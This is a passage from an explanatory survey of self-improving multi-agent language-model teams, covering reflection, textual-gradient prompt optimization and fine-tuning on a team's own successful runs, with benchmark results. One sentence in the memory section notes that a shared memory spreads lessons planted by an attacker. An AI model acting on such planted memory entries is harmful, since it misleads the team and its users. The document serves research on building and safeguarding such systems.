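A reflector that reads everything has to find a few important messages in a very long log, while agents that each read only their own part miss problems that arise between them. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta-Team, a system in which each agent keeps its own log and reviews its own work after the task. Agents that exchanged messages then reread them in pairs and question each other about any problems. Finally, a chairman agent collects suggestions and may change the team's membership or shared rules.

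One task asked which book on a list its owner had read most slowly, in words per day. The web searcher found only estimated word counts for some books and did not mark them as estimates. The planner treated every number as exact, and the team chose the wrong book. Neither agent's log showed an obvious mistake. When the agents received the correct answer after the task, the planner noticed that the correct book's word count looked too high. It asked the web searcher, which confirmed that the number was an estimate. The chairman added a rule that agents must label any value they look up with its source and confidence, and check uncertain values before using them in an important calculation.

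Hao and colleagues let the team practise on about 20 tasks at a time, froze the result and tested it on new tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta-Team averaged 62.7 over nine sets of tasks, compared with 56.1 for the unchanged team and 56.8 for a single agent. The gain over the unchanged team was statistically significant on six of the nine. Three of the four rival self-improvement methods scored below the unchanged team, although Hao and colleagues had themselves adapted the rival methods to these tasks. The practice cost $348 in total, including $172 for the reflection.

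Discussion between agents made reflection more effective. On one set of software tasks, the unchanged team solved 40.8%. Reflection by each agent alone raised this to 44.5%, reflection by one reader of the whole log raised it to 49.8%, and reflection with discussion raised it to 53.9%. Reflection on the team's organization was less reliable without reflection by individual agents. On open-ended research questions, a version without individual reflection scored 47.9, below the unchanged team's 49.5.

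Before Meta-Team stores a change, it checks the format, the budget, whether roles are consistent and whether tools are available. These checks would not stop it from storing the false lesson about the date library.

### Testing changes by removing an agent

*CoEvolve* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments to both the diagnosis and the decision. Its system stores patterns of cooperation as skills, each with one or more stages that different agents can carry out. An orchestrator uses one memory to help assign the stages, and each agent has its own memory of successes and failures. Shi and colleagues argue that skills and memories should change together, because a new way of cooperating is of little use without relevant experience in memory, and a new lesson helps little unless some step in the workflow uses it.

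CoEvolve reruns a failed run from an earlier point with one agent removed. For the run with the repeated 5, it could remove the planner at the start. If the coder then reads the task directly, notices the word "distinct" and succeeds, the planner's message was probably harmful. Removing the tester would reveal nothing, because the program would still be wrong. The method therefore finds agents that cause errors more easily than agents that fail to catch them.

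To locate the change within a rescued run, CoEvolve scores every step in both versions and adds up the differences from the branch point t₀:

Δ(t) = sum from k = t₀ to t of [ u_new(k) − u_failed(k) ]

Here u is the score of a step. The new run overtook the failed one at the first point where Δ becomes positive. CoEvolve uses these points to change what the memories record. In the example, the coder's memory might begin to note whether a plan includes every condition in the task. CoEvolve also creates new skills from other informative stretches of the runs, both good and bad. The team tries each new skill in the following round, and CoEvolve keeps only the useful ones.

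After three rounds of practice on 50 tasks each, the results on 134 new ALFWorld tasks were:

| What CoEvolve changed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% |
| Skills only | 65.7% |
| Memories only | 69.4% |
| Skills and memories | 79.9% |
| Skills and memories, without removing agents | 67.9% |
| Skills and memories, without the trial round | 71.6% |

The best rival, an AutoGen team with G-Memory, solved 75.4% of the tasks, six tasks fewer than CoEvolve. That lead is small, but CoEvolve's score fell by more when the experiments were removed, which suggests that testing a diagnosis and a new skill is worth the extra runs. Part of the improvement over the unchanged team may also come from Qwen3.5-Plus, a different model that wrote the changes during practice but did not take part in the final test.

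### Whether a model can judge its own work

A model that reviews its own plan adds no new information, and self-criticism corrected none of the 26 failures in the DoVer tests. The same objection applies to a team whose members all run on one model, because assigning one copy the role of critic does not change what it knows.

One response is to use a verifier. Reflexion agents receive a signal from their environment showing whether they succeeded, and on some of Meta-Team's software tasks the agents get feedback from tests of their code. A verifier shows that a run failed, but the reflector still has to work out why. In the date example, the lesson was false even though the hidden tests were right. Correct answers are also available mainly for practice tasks, so a team that learns while serving users often has to work without them.

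Another approach is to train a separate critic. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* describes training two models together, one to answer and one to criticize, so that answers improve over several turns. On the MATH 500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.2% for the first answer to 63.2% for a majority vote over five rounds of refinement. Some of this gain may come from the vote, since a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer even without criticism.

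A critic helps most when it has evidence that the agent it critiques lacked. COPPER's reflector was trained on the measured effects of earlier reflections, LIET's receiver can identify which information was missing, and Meta-Team's web searcher could identify which numbers were estimates. For a report or another task with no definite answer, a builder can at least use a different model as judge and give it a list of specific criteria, as Hao and colleagues did for their research questions.

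### What to store and how much to retrieve

A private memory keeps an agent's prompt focused on its own role. A shared memory spreads discoveries to the whole team, but it also spreads false lessons and lessons planted by an attacker. *EvoTeam* (2026) combines the two. Rules for cooperation stay with the team that learned them, while an agent keeps its skills when it joins another team. In the example, the lesson about repeated values belongs in the tester's private memory, and a rule that plans must quote every condition in the task belongs in the team's shared memory.

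The loop can add new lessons to the old ones or rewrite the whole collection. Adding preserves the evidence for each lesson, but duplicates and contradictions build up. LIET's agents rewrite their list each time, which keeps it short, but one careless rewrite can delete a good lesson. Builders who choose rewriting should keep earlier versions so the loop can restore them.

A memory store can stop helping as it grows, even if every lesson in it is true. New lessons increasingly repeat old ones, and a search returns more entries that look relevant but aren't. Experiments with G-Memory show that irrelevant material hurts performance. Retrieving five similar tasks instead of one or two lowered ALFWorld success by 7.7% in one framework. Following two links between tasks instead of one reduced the score on the planning game from 55.24 to 49.79. These tests varied the amount retrieved, not the size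 of the store, but a larger store also contains more near matches that a search can return by mistake.

The simplest remedy is a limit. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version of Reflexion that keeps at most three reflections and drops the oldest when a fourth arrives. Such a limit keeps prompts short, but it discards lessons by age, so three minor failures would erase the tester's lesson about repeated values. CoEvolve ranks its memories instead, using the sum of three terms:

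rank = similarity to the present task + past usefulness + exploration bonus

The exploration bonus raises the rank of entries that have rarely been used. Scoring entries by past usefulness should gradually lower the rank of the false lesson about the date library, if the loop records the failures that lesson causes.

To find out whether a memory store is still helping, a builder can save copies of it at different sizes, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 lessons, and run the same new tasks with each copy and with no memory. If the results with the largest copy are no better than with the smallest, the team is writing and searching lessons it does not need.

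## Passing textual feedback back through the team

With textual feedback, a model criticizes the team's result and turns the criticism into advice for the agent that produced the result. The model then works out what the agents that supplied that agent's input should have done differently, and so on back to the start of the run. The advice for each agent becomes an edit to its prompt. A full backward pass produces advice for every agent that contributed, while reflection may produce only one lesson for one agent.

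### The analogy with backpropagation

The method imitates the training of neural networks, the kind of program that language models are. A network passes its input through several layers of calculation, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then takes a step by moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a team of agents, text takes the place of these numbers:

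| Neural network | Team of agents |
|---|---|
| Weights | Prompts |
| Loss | A written assessment of the result, such as a failed test |
| Gradient | Written advice on how an output or a prompt should change |
| Step | A model rewrites the prompt to follow the advice |

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, write out the analogy for a single prompt θ, an answer y and a loss L:

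∂L/∂θ = ∂y/∂θ × ∂L/∂y

In the textual version, a model first describes how the answer should change to get a better assessment (∂L/∂y), then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer (∂L/∂θ). It then rewrites the prompt. In a neural network, the new weights are θ − α × ∂L/∂θ, where α sets the step size. The textual version has no α, so the model may change one word or replace the whole prompt.

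*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of criticism to improve single prompts. Its program turns each prompt in a small set into many edited versions, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a whole graph of connected steps. Its software works backward through the graph and, for each output, gives a model the inputs that produced that output and the feedback the output has already received. The model then writes feedback for each input. An input that fed several later steps collects feedback from all of them.

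### One backward pass in the example team

In the run with the repeated 5, the backward pass starts from the failed hidden test, in which the program returned 5 instead of 3. The model first writes advice for the tester, because the tester acted last, and then works back to the program and the plan.

| Agent | Advice | New line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The approval was wrong, because none of the three test lists contained a repeated value. | "Test every open case the coder lists, and try repeated values if the program ranks or counts." |
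| Coder | The plan did not say how to treat equal values, and the coder made a choice without telling the tester. | "List for the tester every case that the plan leaves open." |
| Planner | The plan left out the word "distinct", so the coder could not know that equal values count once. | "Quote every condition in the task and name the step that meets it." |

The feedback pass reached the planner's mistake, but it also edited the coder, which had followed its instructions, because the procedure produces advice for every agent. Part of the tester's new line is useless without the coder's new line, so the loop should test the three edits together as well as separately before keeping them.

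### EvoMAC: adding and removing agents

EvoMAC, a system that Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, changes the membership of the team as well as its prompts. It writes whole websites and games from a list of requirements:

1. An organizer agent divides the requirements into subtasks and creates a coding agent for each.
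2. A separate testing team writes unit tests from the same requirements.
3. The software runs the code against the tests and records what passed, what failed and what is missing.
4. A "gradient agent" reads this record and judges, for each coding agent, whether it finished its subtask and whether it introduced errors. It also lists subtasks that nobody has covered.
5. An "updating agent" removes agents that have finished, adds suggested fixes to the prompts of those that made errors, and creates agents for the missing subtasks. It then puts the agents in a new order, and the cycle repeats.

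Step 4 is closer to reflection than to backpropagation, because the gradient agent identifies which agents were at fault in one reading of the test record and doesn't pass advice from agent to agent. The loop also depends on the testing team. Hu and colleagues assume that writing tests is much easier than writing the program, but if the testing team forgot to test repeated values, the same faulty code would pass.

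Hu and colleagues tested EvoMAC on 53 websites and games with 616 requirements in total, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. All the systems below ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the figures are percentages of requirements met or problems solved:

| System | Basic websites | Advanced websites | Basic games | Advanced games | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 62.9 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 30.1 | 88.4 |
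| ChatDev | 62.7 | 43.5 | 53.6 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| EvoMAC | 89.4 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 51.6 | 94.5 |

EvoMAC's headline gain of 34.8 points on basic games is over a single model. It beat ChatDev, the best rival team on that set, by 23.9 points. On HumanEval, it solved about six more problems than two other teams, which both reached 90.9%.

A second set of runs shows where the gains came from:

| Version | Basic websites | Basic games |
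|---|---|---|
| One coder, no feedback | 63.7 | 42.8 |
| Coding team, no feedback | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| One coder and one tester, with test results | 80.8 | 71.7 |
| Both teams, with a model's criticism in place of test results | 78.1 | 55.8 |
| Both teams, with test results | 90.8 | 77.5 |

On games, feedback based on a model's opinion made the team perform worse than no feedback. On websites, one coder and one tester achieved nearly two-thirds of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from running tests and trying again rather than from the larger team.

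### Agentic Neural Networks: global feedback, local feedback and momentum

EvoMAC starts over with each piece of software. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Textual Backpropagation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Neural Network, which instead improves its teams on a set of training tasks and then freezes them. The network divides a task into subtasks, or layers, and keeps a pool of small candidate teams for each layer. A selector agent picks one team per layer, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input.

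When a training run scores too low, the system produces two kinds of feedback. Global feedback covers the whole run: a model compares the result with the correct solution and names the layers that caused the failure. Local feedback covers a single layer and suggests changes to its agents, prompts and links. The paper combines the two in a formula:

local feedback = β × global feedback + (1 − β) × feedback on this layer

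A similar formula adds momentum. In ordinary training, momentum mixes the latest gradient with earlier ones so that a single odd example cannot reverse the direction of change. Here, a model reads the previous adjustment, analyzes why it did not solve the present task, and writes a new suggestion that builds on it. The formulas are best read as instructions to weigh one comment against another, since no text is actually multiplied by β. A revised team enters the pool only if it passes checks on its format, structure and performance.

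With GPT-4, the system solved 80.0% of problems on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 77.6% for Captain Agent, the best rival. It scored 90.2% on the data-analysis set DABench, against 88.3% for Captain Agent, and 89.2% on multiple-choice questions about machine learning, against 88.4% for TextGrad. These leads are small, and many of the rival scores come from earlier papers, so test conditions may differ. On HumanEval the system reached 90.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but Hu and colleagues measured 88.4% for that model alone.

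Ma and colleagues also trained versions without momentum, without the performance check and without the backward pass, repeating each condition three times. The full system scored highest on all four benchmarks. Removing momentum lowered scores most on HumanEval. The teams trained on MATH also improved results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, with no further training. Training for four benchmarks cost about $73.

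### GEPA: keeping a varied set of candidates

An optimizer that always edits its best prompts can get stuck, because further edits to them may no longer help while a weaker version has solved problems that the best one can't. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), avoids this by combining written feedback with a form of evolutionary search. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for a multi-step system. One round works as follows:

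1. GEPA picks a candidate and chooses one of its prompts to edit, taking the prompts in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on a few training tasks and collects the log, the score and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
3. A model reads this material and rewrites the chosen prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same tasks. If the score rises, the candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

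GEPA picks from the candidates that have the top score on at least one validation task, after removing any that another candidate matches or beats everywhere. Candidates that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. In the example, one set of prompts might solve 64 tasks and another 60, including several date tasks that the first set fails. GEPA would keep both sets and could develop either.

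Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both methods started from the same systems, running on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 runs per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
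| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and used 3 to 13 times fewer runs. The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" counts only the 678 runs that GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompts. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, where the system may have needed better mathematics more than better instructions.

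About half of GEPA's gain comes from how it chooses which candidate to edit. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, but by only 6.1 when it always edited the best candidate. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points across six benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) also found that GEPA outperformed TextGrad on a team that researches open-ended questions. Both methods improved minimal prompts enough to match or beat prompts written by experts, but they improved the expert prompts much less.

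### Whether the edits behave like gradients

A small enough step against a gradient lowers the loss on the examples used to compute it. Small changes to many weights also add up:

change in loss ≈ g₁ × d₁ + g₂ × d₂ + …

Here d is the change to a weight and g is that weight's gradient. Edits to prompts aren't guaranteed to have small effects, because one added word can alter every answer. Their benefits aren't guaranteed to add up either. If the planner's new line and the tester's new line would each fix the same four failed tasks, using both lines would still fix only those four.

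Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy with neural network training on single prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Wrong answers in the training data caused no significant loss of accuracy, though they would ruin a neural network. After 100 steps, the prompts showed no sign of memorizing 30 training questions, as a network trained repeatedly on them would start to do. The prompts did not pick up consistently wrong answers either. Asking a model for a new prompt in one request mostly worked about as well as the chain of three requests. The chain was significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when the loop accepted each new prompt without checking it.

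The researchers think edits mostly teach the answer format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, which a model can learn even from a faulty answer key. One very successful prompt included the false claim that every logic puzzle has a definite answer. This raised the score because the model had been too quick to answer "unknown".

These experiments used one model and no teams. When the loop checked new prompts before accepting them, each condition had only five trials, which gave about a 12% chance of detecting even a large difference, so finding none is weak evidence. Despite the result for wrong answers, the content of feedback may matter in other settings. EvoMAC did much better with test results than with a model's criticism. The results may differ because EvoMAC repairs one program, for which a specific error message is useful, while Melcer's prompts had to work for every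 question in a set.

Whether an edit helps can also depend on the type of task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed 2,095 successive revisions by the prompt optimizer DSPy. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its reasoning were associated with gains of about 6 points, and edits that added irrelevant material were associated with similar losses. Only these two of 60 associations remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the study was observational.

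For teams, the most direct evidence comes from Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*. They extended GEPA to edit each agent's prompt separately, one after another. Across nine benchmarks, single agents gained 4.2 points on average, while the averages for four team designs ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.3. Individual results ran from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16. On two benchmarks, the average change fell as the team grew:

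| Agents | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2.4 |
| 4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −0.9 |
| 10 | −2.1 |

The scores move in steps of one or two points, which suggests that each benchmark has only 50 to 100 questions, so chance could account for some of these differences. Still, the downward trend would be expected if separately chosen edits interfere with each other. Scores rose 4.3 points when agents exchanged messages in a fixed format, compared with 1.6 points when they used free text. Builders can therefore make prompt edits more effective by standardizing the messages first.

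Long chains also make feedback less useful. According to *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), feedback grows as it passes back through the steps until it no longer fits in a model's input, and shortening it leaves the earliest agents with generic advice. These problems can begin at 10 to 20 steps. *TextResNet* (2026) reports that TextGrad's results fell quickly as chains lengthened, and that summarizing the feedback made the results worse. Both papers propose rival methods, but their diagnosis fits the example team, where advice to "check the conditions more carefully" would not have told the planner that it had dropped the word "distinct". Advice can also change direction between rounds. In one case from *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025), early feedback asked for more detailed reasoning and later feedback asked for less.

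Defenders of the method concede that the analogy to gradients is loose. *ToolGrad* (2025) states that its "gradients" are not mathematical ones, and Ma and colleagues call theirs suggestions, not derivatives. *Feedback Descent* (2025) accepts that textual feedback can contradict itself and does not guarantee that the loop will settle on a good answer, but argues that a comment still indicates a direction. A search guided only by whether each version is better or worse needs many more trials as the number of possible changes grows, whereas a comment such as "the tests contain no repeated value" rules out most changes at once. The paper proves this advantage only under idealized assumptions. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) develops a more general theory, but it assumes that the agent can tell which explanations are consistent with the feedback,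 which the agent that blamed the date library could not do.

### When to use a backward pass

A backward pass suits a short chain of agents with separate jobs, especially if the log records each agent's input and a verifier reports specific errors. It is more likely than a single reflection to get feedback to a planner whose mistake surfaced two agents later. Plain reflection is simpler when one agent is clearly at fault, and in long chains it avoids the detail lost by passing feedback from agent to agent. None of the evaluations above compares a backward pass with one model reading the whole log, on the same team and budget, so the extra model calls are hard to justify in advance.

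Choosing which agent to edit may matter more than sending advice to all of them. *AgentGrad* (2026) describes a system that intervenes in runs to find the agent worth editing. The system cost an average of $27 per benchmark, and TextGrad cost 3.6 times as much.

EvoMAC's changes are temporary, but GEPA and the Agentic Neural Network produce prompts or teams that stay in use after training. GEPA's prompts can also work with another model. Prompts it developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without further editing, whereas new weights for Qwen3 8B could not be used in GPT-4.1 Mini.

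## Fine-tuning agents on the team's own successful runs

Fine-tuning stores what a team has learned in its model's weights instead of its prompts. The team's own best runs serve as training examples, so nobody has to write model answers by hand. One round has four steps:

1. Run: the team attempts every training task several times, with enough randomness in the model's output that the attempts differ.
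2. Select: a verifier or a judge model picks the runs worth imitating.
3. Split: the software cuts each selected run into examples for each role. For the coder, the input is the task and the plan, and the output is the program.
4. Train: further training makes the model more likely to produce those outputs from those inputs.

The trained team then produces the runs for the next round. *STaR* (2022) describes an early version of this loop for a single model, which learned from its own worked solutions when they reached the right answer.

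### The imitation objective

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Imitation training raises the probability of the tokens in the selected examples by reducing this loss:

loss = − average over trained tokens of log p( token | everything before it )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0 if the model were certain to reproduce every example. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute the loss only on text the agents wrote. The model still sees the prompts and tool results but does not learn to write them. For example, the coder learns to write a program from a plan, but not to write the plan.

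Training can also make an instruction unnecessary. Suppose the tester's prompt tells it to try repeated values during the runs, but the software then deletes that line from the training examples. The model learns to try them without being told. Lee and colleagues do this with the instructions that tell their agents how to divide the work.

The objective treats every message in a successful run as a good one. If the planner and coder make no mistakes, the program passes the hidden tests even when the tester has tried only lists without repeated values, and the tester's careless check becomes a training example. In *SiriuS*, Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) accept this risk because they expect a successful run to contain useful patterns even when nobody can tell which steps mattered. The risk is greater when guessing often works. *STaR* warns that questions with only two possible answers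 let many poor explanations into the training data.

### Selecting runs for the example team

Suppose the team attempts each of its 100 tasks eight times. Of the 800 runs, 480 pass the hidden tests, the same 60% success rate as before. The table shows how many training examples each group of tasks supplies, with and without a cap on the number of runs per task:

| Tasks | Successes per task | No cap | Cap of two | Cap of one |
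|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 8 of 8 | 400 (83.3%) | 100 (62.5%) | 50 (55.6%) |
| 20 medium | 3 of 8 | 60 (12.5%) | 40 (25.0%) | 20 (22.2%) |
| 20 hard | 1 of 8 | 20 (4.2%) | 20 (12.5%) | 20 (22.2%) |
| 10 unsolved | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 480 | 160 | 90 |

Without a cap on examples per task, five out of six examples come from tasks that the team already solves every time. The second-largest function might be one of the hard tasks, solved only in the run where the planner happened to quote the word "distinct". A cap of one would make that run one of 90 examples instead of one of 480.

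Capping the number of successful runs kept per task balances the training data between easy and hard tasks, but it discards data, so the team may need extra runs on the harder tasks to replace it. The loop also needs a rule for choosing among several successful runs of the same task. Keeping the shortest run teaches the team to use fewer tokens, while keeping runs with different plans preserves variety.

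### Preference training

Imitation ignores the 320 failed runs. Preference training can use them, because it compares two outputs for the same input, one better than the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is:

loss = − log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference in brackets. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred output more strongly than the frozen copy does.

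In the example, x could be the task of finding the second-largest distinct value, y⁺ a plan that removes duplicates, and y⁻ a plan that doesn't. The model and its copy start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the good plan's probability and halves the bad plan's, the bracket rises to 1.39. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41.

### Optima: training agents to communicate in fewer words

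Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, used both kinds of training on teams of two agents that share one small model, Llama 3 8B. In the information exchange tasks, the agents answer a question from documents divided between them. In the debate tasks, one agent solves a problem and the other criticizes the solution. Each run receives a reward:

reward = task score − λ₁ × ( tokens used / tokens in the longest run on this task ) + λ₂ × ( 1 / L )

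L measures readability. It is the original model's loss on the least natural message in the run, so ordinary language has a low L and earns a higher reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ ranged from 0.4 to 1, depending on the task.

On most tasks, the first round asks the agents to use a variety of message formats, such as lists or tables, and then deletes those instructions from the training examples. Training continues in one of three ways:

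- Iterative fine-tuning keeps the run with the highest reward on each task, which amounts to a cap of one. It drops runs below a fixed threshold and trains on the best 70% of the rest.
- Iterative DPO treats a conversation as a tree. It returns to promising points in earlier conversations and continues them in new ways, which produces 24 runs per task. A message's score is the average reward of the conversations that continue from it. Two messages form a training pair if they follow the same history, the better one scores well and their scores differ by at least 0.2. This version adds an imitation term to the DPO loss, which could otherwise fall even while the preferred message became less likely.
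- The hybrid alternates the two.

The results below include self-consistency with eight samples. 2WikiMultiHopQA is a set of questions that require combining facts. Its column shows F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The other two columns show accuracy in mathematics. The number of tokens per task is in brackets.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | GSM8K | MATH |
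|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20.5 (140) | 71.5 (231) | 23.9 (330) |
| Self-consistency | 28.7 (1,053) | 80.3 (1,829) | 35.7 (2,601) |
| Untrained debate | 25.9 (544) | 72.5 (515) | 29.8 (1,518) |
| Optima, fine-tuning | 72.4 (61) | 79.5 (312) | 30.1 (830) |
| Optima, DPO | 66.1 (36) | 78.5 (270) | 30.4 (273) |
| Optima, hybrid | 74.2 (55) | 80.4 (247) | 29.3 (488) |

The paper's headline claim is a performance gain of up to 2.8 times with less than 10% of the tokens. This result comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the hybrid scored 74.2 F1, compared with 25.9 for untrained debate, and used 10.1% as many tokens. In mathematics, the benefit was mostly lower token use. The hybrid matched self-consistency on GSM8K with about a seventh of the tokens, but self-consistency remained clearly better on MATH. A team can also use the saved tokens to generate more samples. With majority voting, the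 DPO version reached 84.4 on GSM8K and 36.9 on MATH, using about as many tokens as ordinary self-consistency.

The baselines had no training on these tasks, so the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA reflects both better teamwork and practice at giving the expected kind of answer. Part of the gain carried over between similar tasks. A team fine-tuned on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, scored 56.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But Chen and colleagues found it hard to transfer training from mathematics to science questions.

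The readability term helped even though no person had to read the messages. Without it, the hybrid's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 74.2 to 66.7. In one example, the agents had to say which of two films came out later. An agent trained without the term sent the year 1968 without naming the film, and the team chose the right film only by luck or from the other agent's documents. With the term, each agent sent a film's title and year.

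### One shared model or a separate model for each role

The loop could train the example team's single model on examples from all three roles. It could instead train a separate copy of the model on each role's examples, which takes more memory but lets the roles specialize.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two options on 500 questions about biomedical research, first with an analyst and a solver, and then with a team in which a judge and a critic review the answer:

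| Team | Model | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst and solver | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Analyst and solver | GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Actor, judge and critic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6% | 43.6% |
| Actor, judge and critic | GPT-4o-mini | 66.8% | 59.6% |

Separate weights did better in all four cases, although the smallest gap was only seven questions. The gaps may be larger in the second team because its roles are so different, with an actor that has to commit to an answer and a judge that has to doubt it.

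Agents trained together should be used together. Replacing the trained judge in the GPT-3.5 Turbo team with an untrained one lowered accuracy to 40.2%, below the 47.6% of a team with no training.

Separate weights also help keep the agents' answers diverse. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made three copies of a model to propose answers and three to criticize them. The agents debated 500 problems, and the researchers treated the majority answer to each as correct. Each proposer then trained on its own first answers that agreed with the majority. Each critic trained on debates in which it ended with the majority answer, including some in which it had started with a different one.

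On competition mathematics, the team based on Phi-3, a small open model, scored 58.8% after one round of fine-tuning and 66.0% after five. A team based on Mistral rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers trained a single model on the debates instead, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell, and its answers became more alike. After one round, copies of the single Phi-3 model scored 56.8% when they debated, within the margin of error of the separate models' 58.8%, so separate weights helped mainly over repeated rounds. Using separate models required training and running six models instead of one.

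SiriuS gained much less from a second round. Its score rose by 0.8 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo (four questions out of 500) and by 0.2 points with GPT-4o-mini (one question).

Majority voting lets a team learn without known answers, but it can also reinforce a mistake that most agents share. If most agents overlook the word "distinct", the majority answer for the list 5, 5, 3 is 5, and training on it makes that error more common.

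Agents that share weights can still benefit from training examples divided by role. Lee and colleagues alternate fine-tuning with an evolutionary search over ways to organize the team. They trained one 27-billion-weight model on the conversations of an orchestrator and its helpers, and its work beat the original model's in 68.3% of comparisons. A model trained on single-agent runs won 64.0%, even though it had about 1.4 times as much training text. The experiment shows that team data is useful, but it did not test whether separate weights would work better than shared ones.

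### MAS-GPT: training a model to write whole teams

Fine-tuning can also work at the meta level, where the model learns to design a team instead of playing a role in one. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-GPT*, represent a team as a short Python program. The program contains the agents' prompts, the calls to the model and the order in which outputs pass between agents. MAS-GPT reads a question and writes such a program in one pass. Its training pairs came from a four-step process:

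1. The researchers collected questions with known answers or tests, and more than 40 team designs, some from earlier papers and some of their own.
2. They ran every design on every question and recorded whether the answer was correct.
3. They grouped similar questions and gave each group the design that had solved the most questions in it.
4. A language model adapted the design to each question and wrote an explanation of the choice. The adapted team replaced the original only if it scored at least as well.

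This produced 11,442 pairs with 7,580 different teams, which the researchers used to fine-tune a 32-billion-weight coding model. When they replaced the grouping in step 3 with a random choice of successful design for each question, the score on MATH fell from 68.65 to 60.26, probably because similar questions then came with unrelated designs and the model had no clear pattern to learn.

With Llama 3 70B running the agents, MAS-GPT's teams averaged 65.47 over eight benchmarks, compared with 61.58 for self-consistency, the next-best method. About half of that lead comes from GSM-Hard, a benchmark of arithmetic with large numbers, where the scores were 62.40 and 47.20. When other models ran the agents, the lead was smaller, averaging 1.2 points over five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 points with Qwen2.5 72B.

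*Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* objects that teams written as code often fail to run. More training data made these failures rarer in MAS-GPT, but a builder would still need a fallback. MAS-GPT also finalizes the team's design before work begins. *MAS²* describes a later system that trains three meta-agents, one to generate a team, one to implement it and one to repair it during the task.

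Ye and colleagues trained their team designer, MAS-GPT, once, on runs of teams that mostly began as human designs. To make it self-improving, they would have to run the teams it writes, keep the successful ones and train it again on those.

### Tasks that the team never solves

The ten unsolved tasks in the example supply no training data, whatever the cap. Imitation makes existing successes more frequent, so it works only if the team already succeeds sometimes. STaR, for example, failed to start improving GPT-2, an early language model, even on arithmetic. Progress on the hard tasks may help the team solve a few of the unsolved ones in the next round, but the objective does not directly train for them.

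Hints can supply some of the missing examples. When a SiriuS team fails, another agent sees the correct answer and writes feedback for one member, which then tries again. The software rewrites the new response to remove any mention of the feedback, and the later agents continue from there. If the final answer is now correct, SiriuS adds the repaired run to the training set. On the biomedical questions, these repaired runs added 0.8 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2 with GPT-4o-mini. A hint can also lead an agent to reason backwards from the answer, which it cannot do on a new task.

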